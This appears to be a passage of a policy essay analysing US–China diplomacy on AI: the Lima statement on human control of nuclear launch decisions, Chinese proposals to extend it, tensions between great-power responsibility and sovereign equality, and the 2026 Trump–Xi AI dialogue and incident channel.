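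Ten months later, the two presidents agreed on a principle for nuclear weapons, the most sensitive weapons. Wang and Zhu were too pessimistic if a statement of principle counts as agreement, but about right if agreement requires verifiable limits. Their worry about inspections explains why the presidents could agree on a principle but nothing stricter.

In January 2025, eight weeks after the Lima meeting, American and Chinese members of the Tsinghua–Brookings Track II project discussed their work in public (Brookings, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, 2025). Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said the two teams had found they agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed the principle. The scholars may well have helped bring about the endorsement, but Washington had held the same position since 2022,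 so any influence they had would have been mainly on Beijing.

Xiao Qian cited a different precedent, the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion. She asked why Chinese and American scholars shouldn't agree on terms for AI if five governments could agree on such sensitive words. Her colleague Dong Ting said that the teams discussed "meaningful human control" both to find a shared definition and to learn how their different technical traditions and security cultures led them to understand it differently. Lu Chuanying, who had taken part in the project's war games, remembered almost everyone insisting on a human in the loop. He added that people still had a long way to go in understanding AI on the battlefield.

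This is more cautious than one might expect from people whose principle two presidents had just endorsed. Dong's remark is especially relevant to the Lima statement, because two governments can endorse "human control" in good faith and later discover, possibly too late in a crisis, that they meant different things.

Sun's article of May 2026 is the fullest Chinese proposal for building on the statement. He describes the agreement as one on "ensuring that nuclear weapons are always under human control", and as a clear red line for military AI. The presidents affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while Sun's wording would also cover their storage, movement, targeting and flight. He may only have been paraphrasing, but his wording overstates how much the two countries have already agreed.

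Sun wants to build on it in two directions, which AI Safety in China calls "horizontal" and "vertical". Horizontally, China and the United States would encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle, and promote statements about it at the UN. They could also apply it to other strategic systems that help to deter an attack, although Sun would leave defining these systems to Track II talks at first. Vertically, the two countries would work out detailed rules on risk. They would divide nuclear weapons systems and possible conflicts into steps, look for the dangers at each step and agree on red lines. Sun thinks they should also consider how AI could make nuclear forces safer.

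### Proof that the two governments can agree

People who call the Lima statement a precedent may mean that it proves the two governments can agree, that it contains a rule they can extend to other cases, or that it commits later governments. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The claim that China and the United States can agree is the most convincing. Xi and Biden reached the agreement four months after China had broken off nuclear arms control talks over Taiwan. They did so even though Russia opposed similar language and Xi objected to American chip controls at the same meeting. The agreement is evidence against the view that the two countries can't agree on anything about AI while they compete.

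The obvious objection is that the statement required no concessions. Neither country had to cancel a program or admit an inspector. Sullivan himself told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Leaders also like to control their own nuclear weapons, so each government had a strong selfish reason to keep the decision to use them in human hands, whatever the other did.

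That reply is mostly right. The Lima statement required neither government to give anything up, so it is poor evidence that a sense of duty was at work or that either government would make a sacrifice for the sake of the world. It is better evidence that the two bureaucracies can agree on a text, though they needed more than a year to agree on one sentence that neither side had much reason to oppose. At that speed, an agreement about training frontier models would be out of date before the governments announced it.

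The promise was also easy to make because neither government needed to verify it. No satellite could show whether a person or a program would give the order to launch, but neither side had much to gain by cheating. A company or government that secretly broke a limit on AI training, however, could gain a great deal. Success in Lima is therefore better evidence that the two governments can make other promises they would keep anyway, such as the incident channel they agreed on in 2026, than that they can agree to limit the AI race.

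### A rule to extend to other cases

The nuclear powers have already done much of Sun's horizontal extension separately. In August 2022, Britain and France joined the United States in committing to human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Lima sentence, which they would be asked to adopt, is narrower than that policy. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. India said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control, and Pakistan also supports the principle. A joint statement by all of them wouldn't change much about how any of them runs its forces, but it would still be worth having because a government would find it harder to justify breaking a joint promise than a separate one.

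The UN is a harder place to begin than Sun suggests. Mexico proposed the resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, and the General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Its preamble takes note of the Lima affirmation and urges other states to make similar declarations, so its supporters treated Lima as a precedent. But of the two countries that made the affirmation, China abstained and the United States voted against the resolution, along with Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

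*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from the Singapore international studies school RSIS, gives the nuclear powers' reasons. The United States, Britain and France complained that the text did not reflect the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first.

The complaint about benefits has some merit. Better software could catch false alarms as well as cause them, and Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, also abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favor but said the text could have done more to show how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Egypt's delegate, by contrast, regretted that Mexico had weakened the text to find common ground and that the nuclear powers had "still elected to turn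 their back", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

Neither vote contradicts the Lima sentence. China and the United States could sincerely want humans to decide on nuclear use and still object to a demand that covers their entire command systems. But the votes are evidence against the idea that the rule agreed in Lima was already spreading. China declined a broad text in Seoul, accepted a narrow one in Lima and abstained on a broad one at the UN, which suggests that the Lima text was deliberately narrow.

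The American vote is a bigger problem for Sun, who wants the two countries to promote the principle together at the UN and does not mention the resolution. Washington has become hostile to any UN involvement in AI. It voted for a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one a year later, which passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, as Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States explained that it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

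Neither China nor the United States signed the declaration at the February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. China had also declined to sign at the previous summit, in Seoul, but the United States had endorsed that document, so its position was a step back. Declining to sign a broad declaration on military AI does not mean rejecting human control over nuclear weapons, but it leaves Sun with fewer forums in which to pursue the principle.

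His idea of applying the principle to other strategic systems has more promise in theory. The reason for keeping a person in charge of nuclear use, that a mistake would be catastrophic and irreversible, also applies to some attacks with conventional weapons. If an AI system destroyed the satellites that a country uses to detect nuclear attack, its leaders might conclude that missiles were on the way. Su and colleagues warn that non-nuclear weapons with AI could threaten nuclear command systems in this way. An agreement that only a human may decide to attack another country's nuclear warning satellites would go only slightly further than the Lima statement, and neither side would have to reveal how its command system works.

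The vertical extension matters more, because it would cover the warning filter and the target recommender. Sun's method of going through the process step by step is useful, and even a crude version of it, using the three imaginary systems, shows that most of the danger comes before the decision. The two governments could start with rules that don't require them to share secrets, such as the details of a particular radar. They could agree, for example, that no AI system may be the only source of a warning that reaches the president, or that officers must always be able to see the original data.

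In May 2026 the Trump administration used wider wording than the Lima sentence, telling the same review conference that the United States would keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. If China accepted the word "informing", the two countries would share a principle that covered early warning and targeting. China declined that wording in Seoul, so accepting it would be a real concession and a much better sign than endorsing the Lima sentence again.

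The United States and China could extend the rule in the Lima statement but have not yet done so. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice. Two months later its director, Kimball, called the principle necessary but insufficient and urged Trump and Xi to start such talks at their Washington summit. The two leaders agreed there on a broader AI dialogue.

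### A commitment for later governments

The Lima statement is a very weak legal commitment. It isn't a treaty, and neither government promised to do anything by a certain date. When a reporter asked whether Trump had given any assurance that he would carry out the agreement, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not." He hoped the next administration would take the agreement forward, but said it would make its own decisions.

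Governments sometimes keep their predecessors' political promises, because breaking them is embarrassing or because the reasons for them still hold. The Trump administration has kept to the substance of the Lima promise. In its May 2026 report, it promised a human in the loop "in all cases", which goes further than Lima. But it was restating American policy, and Biden's government had used almost the same words in its Nuclear Posture Review in October 2022, two years before the Lima meeting. Congress has also made it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. American policy would probably be the same today if Xi and Biden had never met in Lima.

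The statement changed more for China than for the United States. The Arms Control Association's list of national commitments includes none from China before Lima. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the Chinese government wrote that humans must take ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. This is broader than the Lima sentence, and China published it ten months after Biden left office. That suggests Beijing regards human control as its own policy and not merely as a favor to Biden.

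Neither record includes a joint reaffirmation by Trump and Xi. If China believed the United States was automating its launch decisions, it could cite the Lima statement as a shared commitment and ask for an explanation. If the two countries had only separate national policies, each could change its own without consulting the other. A joint reaffirmation would require little of Trump and Xi, so its absence after several meetings in 2026 is a small reason to doubt that either government still treats the Lima statement as a commitment.

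### Xi's wider phrase about human control

At the White House in September 2026, Xi said that China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The phrase sounds like the Lima sentence applied to all AI, and that reading would help Sun's argument if it were correct.

But the idea behind the phrase predates Lima. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control, and Wang and Zhu wrote in January 2024 that Chinese and American principles for civilian AI both emphasized human control over machines. Xi could have said the same thing in 2026 even if he and Biden had never discussed nuclear weapons.

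The two statements also differ in what they require. Keeping AI under human control means that people can direct or stop it, while the Lima sentence reserves a particular decision for people. The general phrase therefore covers far more systems but requires less of each one. If a bank lets an AI system trade shares all day while a manager watches and can switch it off, most people would say that the system is under human control, even though no person makes the individual trades. If a government ran its nuclear forces this way, a machine could order a launch unless somebody stopped it in time, which is surely what Xi and Biden meant to exclude.

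Xi's phrase resembles the Lima sentence more than it extends it. The Chinese white paper comes closer to an extension because it covers weapons in general, not just nuclear ones, but it states only China's position. A real extension would be a joint text that reserved further decisions for people, such as whether to attack another country's early-warning satellites or launch a cyberattack on its power grid. The two governments would then have to specify which decisions they meant, which Xi's phrase allows them to put off.

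## Whether special duties fit with opposition to hegemony

Under Sun's plan for the Lima statement, China and the United States would agree on a rule first and other countries would adopt it later. That order is awkward for Beijing, which also maintains that all states are equal and none may dominate the others. If every country has the same right to decide how the world governs AI, China and the United States need a good reason to begin without the others.

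A country can hold that great powers have special duties and still oppose hegemony, because special duties conflict with equality only when they bring a special right to decide for others. Suppose every household in a village has one vote at the village meeting, and two households own the only fire engines. Those two have a duty that their neighbors lack, and they need to talk to each other about who covers which street, but their votes still count the same as everyone else's. They would stop treating their neighbors as equals if they also wrote the building code between themselves and told the others to follow it. Chinese writers on AI are often vague about whether great-power responsibility includes a right of that kind.

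### Sovereign equality in official texts

The fullest official case for equality is the Global Governance Initiative, a program for reforming international institutions that Xi announced on 1 September 2025. (The 2023 initiative with a similar name deals only with AI.) The *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists five principles: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centered approach and real results. The ministry calls sovereign equality "the foremost premise" of global governance. It extends the principle beyond legal standing, saying that every country, whatever its size, strength or wealth, should take part in global governance, make decisions in it and benefit from it "as equals".

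The ministry names AI among the fields that most urgently need governing. In new fields it wants countries to base rules on "extensive consensus" and to avoid "discriminatory and exclusionary arrangements". If two governments wrote a rule on AI by themselves, it would lack that consensus until many others had agreed to it.

*More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, goes a little further by opposing "dominance by a few countries" as well as hegemony. The addition matters because hegemony usually means domination by one state, so two states that ran AI together could otherwise claim that neither was a hegemon. Elsewhere, the white paper opposes only domination by "a select few developed nations". China doesn't count itself as a developed nation, so that wording alone would leave it free to lead. The white paper also says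 that the initiative's success depends on major countries "bearing a sense of responsibility", but it doesn't explain how their responsibility differs from everyone else's.

Officials have applied these ideas to AI several times. On 5 June 2026, three weeks after Xi and Trump agreed to start an AI dialogue, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about Western claims that the AI race had become a contest between China and the United States. Mao Ning, a ministry spokesperson, replied that AI "should not be owned by major countries", according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). The Chinese wording, carried by Sina News, is closer to "AI is not the exclusive preserve of major countries". This claim is weaker, and someone who thought two countries should lead could easily accept it.

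In August, reporters asked about an American plan to tell members of a US-led AI partnership that they couldn't also belong to "duplicative initiatives", presumably including the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Lin Jian, another spokesperson, replied that China opposed "camp-based confrontation" on AI and that all countries had the right to choose their partners (Xinhua, *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI*, 2026).

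Most of these statements are complaints about the United States and are less informative about what it and China may do together. Fu Ying's essay has the same gap. Fu assigns "significant governance responsibilities" to the two foremost AI nations and later praises the Global Governance Initiative for its commitment to sovereign equality, without asking whether special responsibilities are compatible with that equality.

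### Trump's "G2"

Trump raised the question more bluntly after meeting Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, when he called the occasion a "G2" meeting. The term comes from an older American proposal that the two countries manage world problems together. The Obama administration never officially adopted the idea, partly because American allies were worried and China was cautious, according to *China in Transition*, a series from the Japanese economic research institute RIETI. In 2009 the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, called the idea of joint rule by the two countries "baseless and wrong", according to The Star's *'Not enthusiastic'* (2025).

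Beijing's first reply to Trump was much gentler. On 31 October an Indian journalist asked Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, whether a G2 was emerging. Guo neither accepted nor rejected the term. In the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on October 31, 2025* (2025), he repeats Xi's line that the two countries can "jointly shoulder our responsibility as major countries". He then calls China the largest developing country and a member of the Global South, and promises that it will "forever stand together with fellow developing countries".

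Trump's G-2 remark was interpreted in different ways. Press Trust of India reported in *China welcomes Trump's G-2 remark* (2025) that China had "reacted favourably". Dominic Chiu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told The Star that Chinese leaders probably welcomed the remark in private because it acknowledged their equal status. According to Fortune (2025), Zhao Minghao, a Chinese scholar of relations with the United States, denied that the term implied joint rule of the world. Another commentator quoted by Fortune took it to mean that Europe no longer mattered, "let alone Japan or India".

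Foreign Minister Wang Yi was firmer on 8 March 2026, when the American broadcaster NBC asked whether China would accept a G2 as a framework for global problems. In his answer, published in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2026), he said that the planet has more than 190 countries, that China would never seek hegemony, and that it rejected "the logic that the world can be run by major countries". The Indian newspaper Daily Excelsior took this as a plain refusal in *China spurns G2 global co-governance, says world needs collective efforts*. But Wang also said that major countries have more resources and capabilities, and should therefore "be more generous, shoulder more responsibilities", and set an example in keeping to the rules.

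Guo had spoken a day after a trade truce, so he probably didn't want to contradict Trump. The tone changed more than the substance, since Guo and Wang both accepted the responsibilities. Wang added that these don't include running the world.

In September 2026, Wang gave opposition to hegemony another meaning. Briefing reporters after Xi's visit to Washington, he defined "reciprocity" between the two countries as neither standing above the other and neither engaging in hegemonic or bullying behavior, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-US relationship* (2026). This definition protects China from the United States, but it doesn't protect third countries such as Brazil, because two governments could treat each other with full reciprocity and still decide other countries' affairs.

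### Three reconciliations and a test

In his March answer, Wang said that major countries have extra duties and no extra privileges. This is the only way of reconciling special duties with opposition to hegemony that a Chinese official has clearly stated. Two others are reconstructions from Chinese texts. One is that China and the United States act first and the UN then decides, which combines Sun's plan for the nuclear principle with Beijing's insistence on the UN's central role. The other is that China includes developing countries in the talks by speaking for them. Guo implied something like this when he moved straight from joint responsibility with the United States to solidarity with the Global South.

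Suppose the United States and China agree that no company may release a powerful AI model until independent testers have checked whether it would help people make biological weapons or break into computer networks. The two governments then ask all other states to adopt the same rule.

| Reconciliation | Who consents | Who pays | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties without privileges | China and the United States, each for itself | The two governments and their companies | Every other state |
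| The two act first, the UN then decides | The two at first, and later each state that joins | Whoever the UN negotiations settle on | Any state, including the first two |
| China speaks for developing countries | The two, with no direct consent from the countries China speaks for | Mainly the United States and other rich countries, if China bargains well | Every state in law, though poor ones may depend on the help on offer |

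If great powers had special duties but no special privileges, Kenya could decline the rule, though it would still have to do without any model that American and Chinese companies held back. That is a loss, but Kenya has no right to another country's dangerous product, so nobody would be dominating it. France is a harder case because it has its own AI developers. If France refused and a French company released an untested model, every country would face the danger. China and the United States could offer France money, test methods and arguments, but if they threatened it with sanctions, they would be claiming a right to enforce their rule on others, which is a privilege.

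This weakness is fairly small for now. In a People's Daily interview translated by Pekingnology, the Tsinghua scholar Xue Lan said that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to develop the largest models. The weakness will grow as more countries catch up.

Writing the first draft is also a privilege, even if no other country has to sign it. The two governments would decide what counts as a powerful model, and would prefer a definition that suits their own companies. If the tests cost $5 million per model, they would add 1 percent to the cost of a $500 million training run but 50 percent to that of a $10 million one. A flat rule could therefore burden a small French or Indian developer far more than the companies whose governments wrote it. If Wang's "more generous" applies here, the two leading states should pay for some of the testing abroad.

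Sending the rule to the UN would deal with the drafting problem if other states could change the text. If they could only approve it, UN involvement would add legitimacy but little equality. Xue thinks a country that refuses to carry out a UN measure faces moral condemnation. But General Assembly resolutions usually aren't binding, and a treaty binds only the states that join it, so states could still refuse a rule adopted through the UN.

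Climate policy offers an encouraging precedent. According to RIETI, the joint US–China climate statement of 2014 helped lead to the Paris Agreement a year later. Other countries had most of that year to bargain, and under the agreement each country could choose its own emissions target. The testing rule would be more demanding, since every country would have to adopt the same one.

The American government is the main obstacle to the UN step. At Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). In July, Xi had called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date" (*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, 2026). But Beijing is also less supportive of the UN when the UN asks for more than Beijing has agreed to. China abstained in 2025 when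 the General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems that went well beyond the Lima statement. A government that meant to let the UN decide on testing would have to accept that the rule might be stricter than it wanted.

The idea that China speaks for developing countries is the weakest of the three. China could use it to do some good, such as by insisting on free testing tools for poor countries. But no country has authorized China to bargain with the United States on its behalf, and the Chinese government says in its own white paper that every state has an equal right to participate and deliberate. Developing countries' interests also differ from China's. Chinese companies want to sell AI in Kenya, while Kenya may want strict tests of Chinese models, and India has its own AI companies and a long rivalry with China. The members of the Shanghai organization could give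 China a mandate and ask it to report back. Until they or another group do so, China can listen to developing countries before the talks but can't agree to anything on their behalf.

The best starting point is therefore for the two governments to accept duties without privileges. Once they want their rule to apply to anyone else, they also need to take the UN step.

### The Security Council, nuclear weapons and climate

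China already belongs to three arrangements that give states unequal roles, and its positions in them are not uniform.

The most obvious privilege is the veto held by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The UN Charter's first principle is sovereign equality, but the Charter also lets any one of the five block a substantive resolution. All UN members have to carry out the Council's binding decisions. States consented to these rules by joining the UN, and they can't take the veto away, because each permanent member can also block amendments to the Charter. In return, the five have some extra duties, including paying a larger share of peacekeeping costs than their incomes alone would require.

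The People's Republic has held China's Security Council seat since 1971 and uses the veto. In January 2007, for example, China and Russia blocked a resolution on Burma. Beijing favors more seats for developing countries, especially African ones, but it hasn't offered to give up its own veto or joined the French and Mexican proposal that permanent members refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity. In his September briefing, Wang cited the permanent seats of China and the United States when he described their "shared responsibility" to uphold the postwar order. He was discussing militarism, not AI, but he derived a responsibility directly from a privilege.

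The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is even more relevant, because its history is quite close to "the two act first, the UN then decides". Two leading states, the United States and the Soviet Union, presented identical drafts in August 1967. States without nuclear weapons then pressed for changes, including firmer promises of disarmament talks and access to peaceful nuclear technology. The General Assembly endorsed the result in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

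Beijing, which didn't yet hold China's UN seat, denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a scheme by the two superpowers to keep their nuclear monopoly. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, early enough to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, and it joined as one in 1992. Any state could refuse to sign, and India, Pakistan and Israel did. India still objects that the treaty is discriminatory, much as China once did.

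To China's credit, it has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first or against countries that have none. It took on these duties even though the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require them. But the treaty does require its members to pursue disarmament talks in good faith. China broke off arms control talks with Washington in 2024, and by most outside estimates its arsenal has roughly doubled since 2020.

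In climate law, China stresses its identity as a developing country. Under "common but differentiated responsibilities", rich countries have to help poorer ones pay for climate action. The 1992 climate convention doesn't list China among the countries that must pay, and the Paris Agreement only encourages countries not on that list to contribute. All parties consented to both agreements, and each can withdraw, as the United States has done from Paris. China now emits more carbon dioxide each year than the United States and the European Union together, but it still describes itself as a developing country and treats its climate aid to others as voluntary.

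The developing-country claim has a fair basis, since China's income per person is roughly a sixth of America's and the United States has emitted far more over its history. China also accepts some climate duties on its own terms. It set its own new emissions targets, and at the press conference where he answered the G2 question, Guo said they showed "its image as a responsible major country".

| Arrangement | China's position | Its privilege | Its extra duty |
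|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Permanent member | A veto | A higher share of peacekeeping costs |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Recognized nuclear-weapon state | Nuclear weapons that most members gave up | Disarmament talks in good faith |
| Climate agreements | Developing country | No obligation to fund others | Emissions targets that it chooses |

### Reactions outside China and the United States

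Other countries have had little chance to accept or reject joint leadership on AI, because China and the United States haven't yet proposed a rule for them to adopt. Most of the available responses come from commentators, and they are more about countries being left out than about countries being dominated.

In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, the economist García Herrero (2026) calls everyone outside the US and China the "N-2 group". Writing in the Brussels Times the day after the White House talks, she complained that Europe had "no seat at the AI table". She expects the two governments to manage their own incidents bilaterally, while Washington runs a club for allies and Beijing runs one for the Global South, leaving Europe to regulate products it doesn't make.

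European officials had asked for more restraint on frontier AI. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, endorsed slowing development on 16 September, and eight EU member states backed a call at the UN for control of the most advanced models. García Herrero thinks the two presidents ignored them. If she is right, Europe's grievance is mainly that the leading states are doing too little, and many Europeans might welcome a testing rule even if they had no part in the first draft.

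Indian reactions focus more on rank. The journalist who questioned Guo warned that a G2 would have "wide ramifications" for the global order. *Why China Rejects the G2*, an analysis from India's World, presents Beijing's response as part of a "narrative game" with Trump. Countries that joined the American AI partnership will have a more practical problem if Washington goes ahead with its plan to make them choose. Lin is right to defend their freedom to choose, and that defense would have to apply equally to a country that turned down a Chinese proposal.

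### How much of the charge of inconsistency survives

Critics can use this record to accuse Beijing of choosing whichever identity suits it, acting as a great power in Security Council votes and as a developing country when governments negotiate who pays for climate action. The ministry's concept paper on global governance calls China both "a permanent member" of the Council and "the biggest developing country" in a single sentence. Critics could add that, on AI, China wants Washington to treat it as one of two leaders while other countries treat it as a peer.

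The best Chinese reply is that China is both a great power and a developing country. It is very large but still much poorer per person than the United States, so it can have a great deal of power and a limited ability to pay. Equality among states has also never meant identical duties, as climate law shows. China didn't invent the veto system, and if it alone gave up its veto, the United States and Russia would still have theirs. Beijing can also point to a real concession it made in September 2025, when Premier Li Qiang said that China would no longer seek new special treatment as a developing country in World Trade Organization negotiations.

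This reply refutes the charge that special duties contradict equality in principle. A Chinese duty to talk to Washington about AI, or to test Chinese models, takes nothing away from any other country. The reply is much less convincing about privilege. China understandably refuses to give up its veto while other countries keep theirs, but it could join France in promising not to use it during mass atrocities, and would lose little by doing so. China's acceptance of nuclear-weapon status also shows that its objection to a two-power bargain can fade once China benefits too. Other countries therefore have some reason to doubt a general promise that China will claim no privileges over AI.

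The charge is strongest on money. In the March answer, Wang said major countries should be more generous, so China would be among those paying. Under the 2025 concept paper, "developed countries" should provide more resources while developing countries should "do their best", which lets China decide how much to give. If the two governments wrote a testing rule and Kenya asked who would pay for its testers, China and the United States would split the cost under the first text, but the United States would pay under the second.

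China's pledges so far are real but modest. At the World AI Conference in July, Xi described China as a "responsible major country" that provides public goods in AI. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, and application centers with six regional and international groupings. Divided evenly among about 130 developing countries, the training places come to roughly eight per country each year. *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026), a comment on the June white paper from the British think tank Chatham House, also finds global ambitions alongside "financial restraint".

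Income per person is a reasonable guide to how much a country should pay for climate aid, because cutting emissions affects the whole economy. AI testing costs little compared with building the models, and a few rich companies bear that cost, so income per person is a poor guide to how much a country should pay for it. China can fairly call itself a developing country and still pay for testing as a leading AI state. If it asked to pay less because it is a developing country, it would give up much of its claim to special responsibility.

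## Whether the talks of 2026 bear the argument out

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. These meetings can show whether China and the United States act as if they had a special duty to talk, and whether talking has achieved anything. They can't prove that the duty exists, since governments can act this way without being obliged to.

### Beijing in May

Four days after the Beijing summit ended on 15 May, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave more or less the whole Chinese argument when he added that, as "two leading AI powers", the countries need to work together on AI for the common welfare of the international community.

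The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the same summit mentions 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm exports, the return of American poultry, and new boards for trade and investment, but not AI. In Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR compares the two sides' announcements on eight subjects, from beef to Taiwan, but not on AI. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concluded that Washington came away "advertising deals" and Beijing "advertising a doctrine". A promise to talk about AI fits more easily into Beijing's account of the summit than Washington's.

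Trump did confirm part of it on the flight home, telling reporters that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", but he didn't name any, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). In a Fox News interview reproduced by Geopolitechs, he said he wanted some guardrails but found them hard to impose while the two countries were competing. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was more definite, saying that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking". So the American side had only mentioned the dialogue in interviews, although Beijing had formally announced it.

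### From New York to the White House

In July, Reuters reported that the two governments were planning AI talks for September, with Bessent leading the American side. Quartz (2026) noted that these would be the first official AI talks of Trump's presidency. They took place in New York on Sunday, 20 September, as part of trade talks between Bessent, the US trade representative Jamieson Greer and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's report, reprinted as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers trade first and says in its last sentence that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, gives one detail of the discussion, an American proposal for an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats.

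Trump spent the rest of that week lowering expectations. On Tuesday he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI rather than rein it in, and would reject any global mechanism to control it. On Thursday, a few hours before meeting Xi, he posted that "super intelligence", his name for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added that China took the same position and that America's guardrail was its Department of Justice.

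*'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes the post alongside the Chinese readout of their meeting, which gives a different impression of China's position. In the readout, Xi proposes that the two sides "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", which goes further than leaving things exactly where they are. Still, Trump may have been partly right. Xi also said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", which sounds more like a complaint about chip controls than a request for limits. Neither leader seems to have proposed any restriction on what companies may build.

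The two governments' lists of outcomes differ much less than their leaders' remarks did. Both include the dialogue and the incident channel. The White House promised the next exchange by November, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) puts the next "round" in November.

The two governments still disagreed about what the dialogue was for. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to prevent misuse of AI together, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026), while the White House promised only to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. China wants the UN to have the central role in AI rules, so Kratsios was ruling out the outcome that Beijing says such talks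 should eventually lead to.

### The incident channel

The channel is the one thing the two governments have agreed to build. Berkowitz notes that some people have likened it to the Cold War "red telephone", a comparison that is a little generous so far. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline on 20 June 1963 and had it working by 30 August, about ten weeks later. Ten weeks after Xi left Washington, neither government appears to have announced that the AI channel was working. In mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still didn't say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

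The channel's purpose is also unclear. The American proposal in New York covered incidents that threaten national security. The sender has to decide whether an incident is that serious, but the danger of a misreading depends on how it looks to the receiver. Suppose a Chinese company loses control of an AI agent, which gets into a Texas power company's computers and copies some files. The Chinese company checks its logs, finds a harmless malfunction that doesn't seem to put anyone's security at risk, and reports nothing. The Texas company sees a Chinese intruder in the power grid. A better rule would require each side to report any system that has escaped into the other's networks, however trivial the cause.

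### Shenzhen in November

Bessent described the talks more ambitiously in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is more concrete than the September texts. It is also close to what Xiao had proposed in August, since governments can compare test methods without opening their laboratories.

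Bessent also said that the two countries should show how great powers can combine competition with the "responsibilities of leadership". A Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik translated "great powers" as *daguo*, so its readers could see an American official making an argument very like China's. In 2005 Robert Zoellick, speaking to the same committee, had asked China to become responsible. Bessent spoke of a responsibility both countries share, which is a real change in American language. But it was one phrase in a prepared speech nine days before a summit. Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department issued the new chip rule, which Bessent's own department had helped to write.

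Xi said in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua. According to the Chinese account, the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but the account doesn't mention any agreement on AI. Euronews reported that Trump spoke against regulation.

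Then, on 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Xinhua hadn't mentioned this agreement. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that he counted it among the trip's major achievements. If Beijing confirms the agreement, it will go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

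There are two reasons for caution. First, only the American side has described the agreement, whereas both governments published the Lima sentence. Xi probably did say something of the kind, since China's 2025 arms control white paper already demands human control over weapons systems, but a cabinet secretary's summary on television is weaker evidence than a published text. Second, Bessent gave a narrower version later in the interview, when he said that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That version would let a general approve an air campaign and then leave a machine to pick the targets, whereas the broader one would require at least that someone be involved in each choice.

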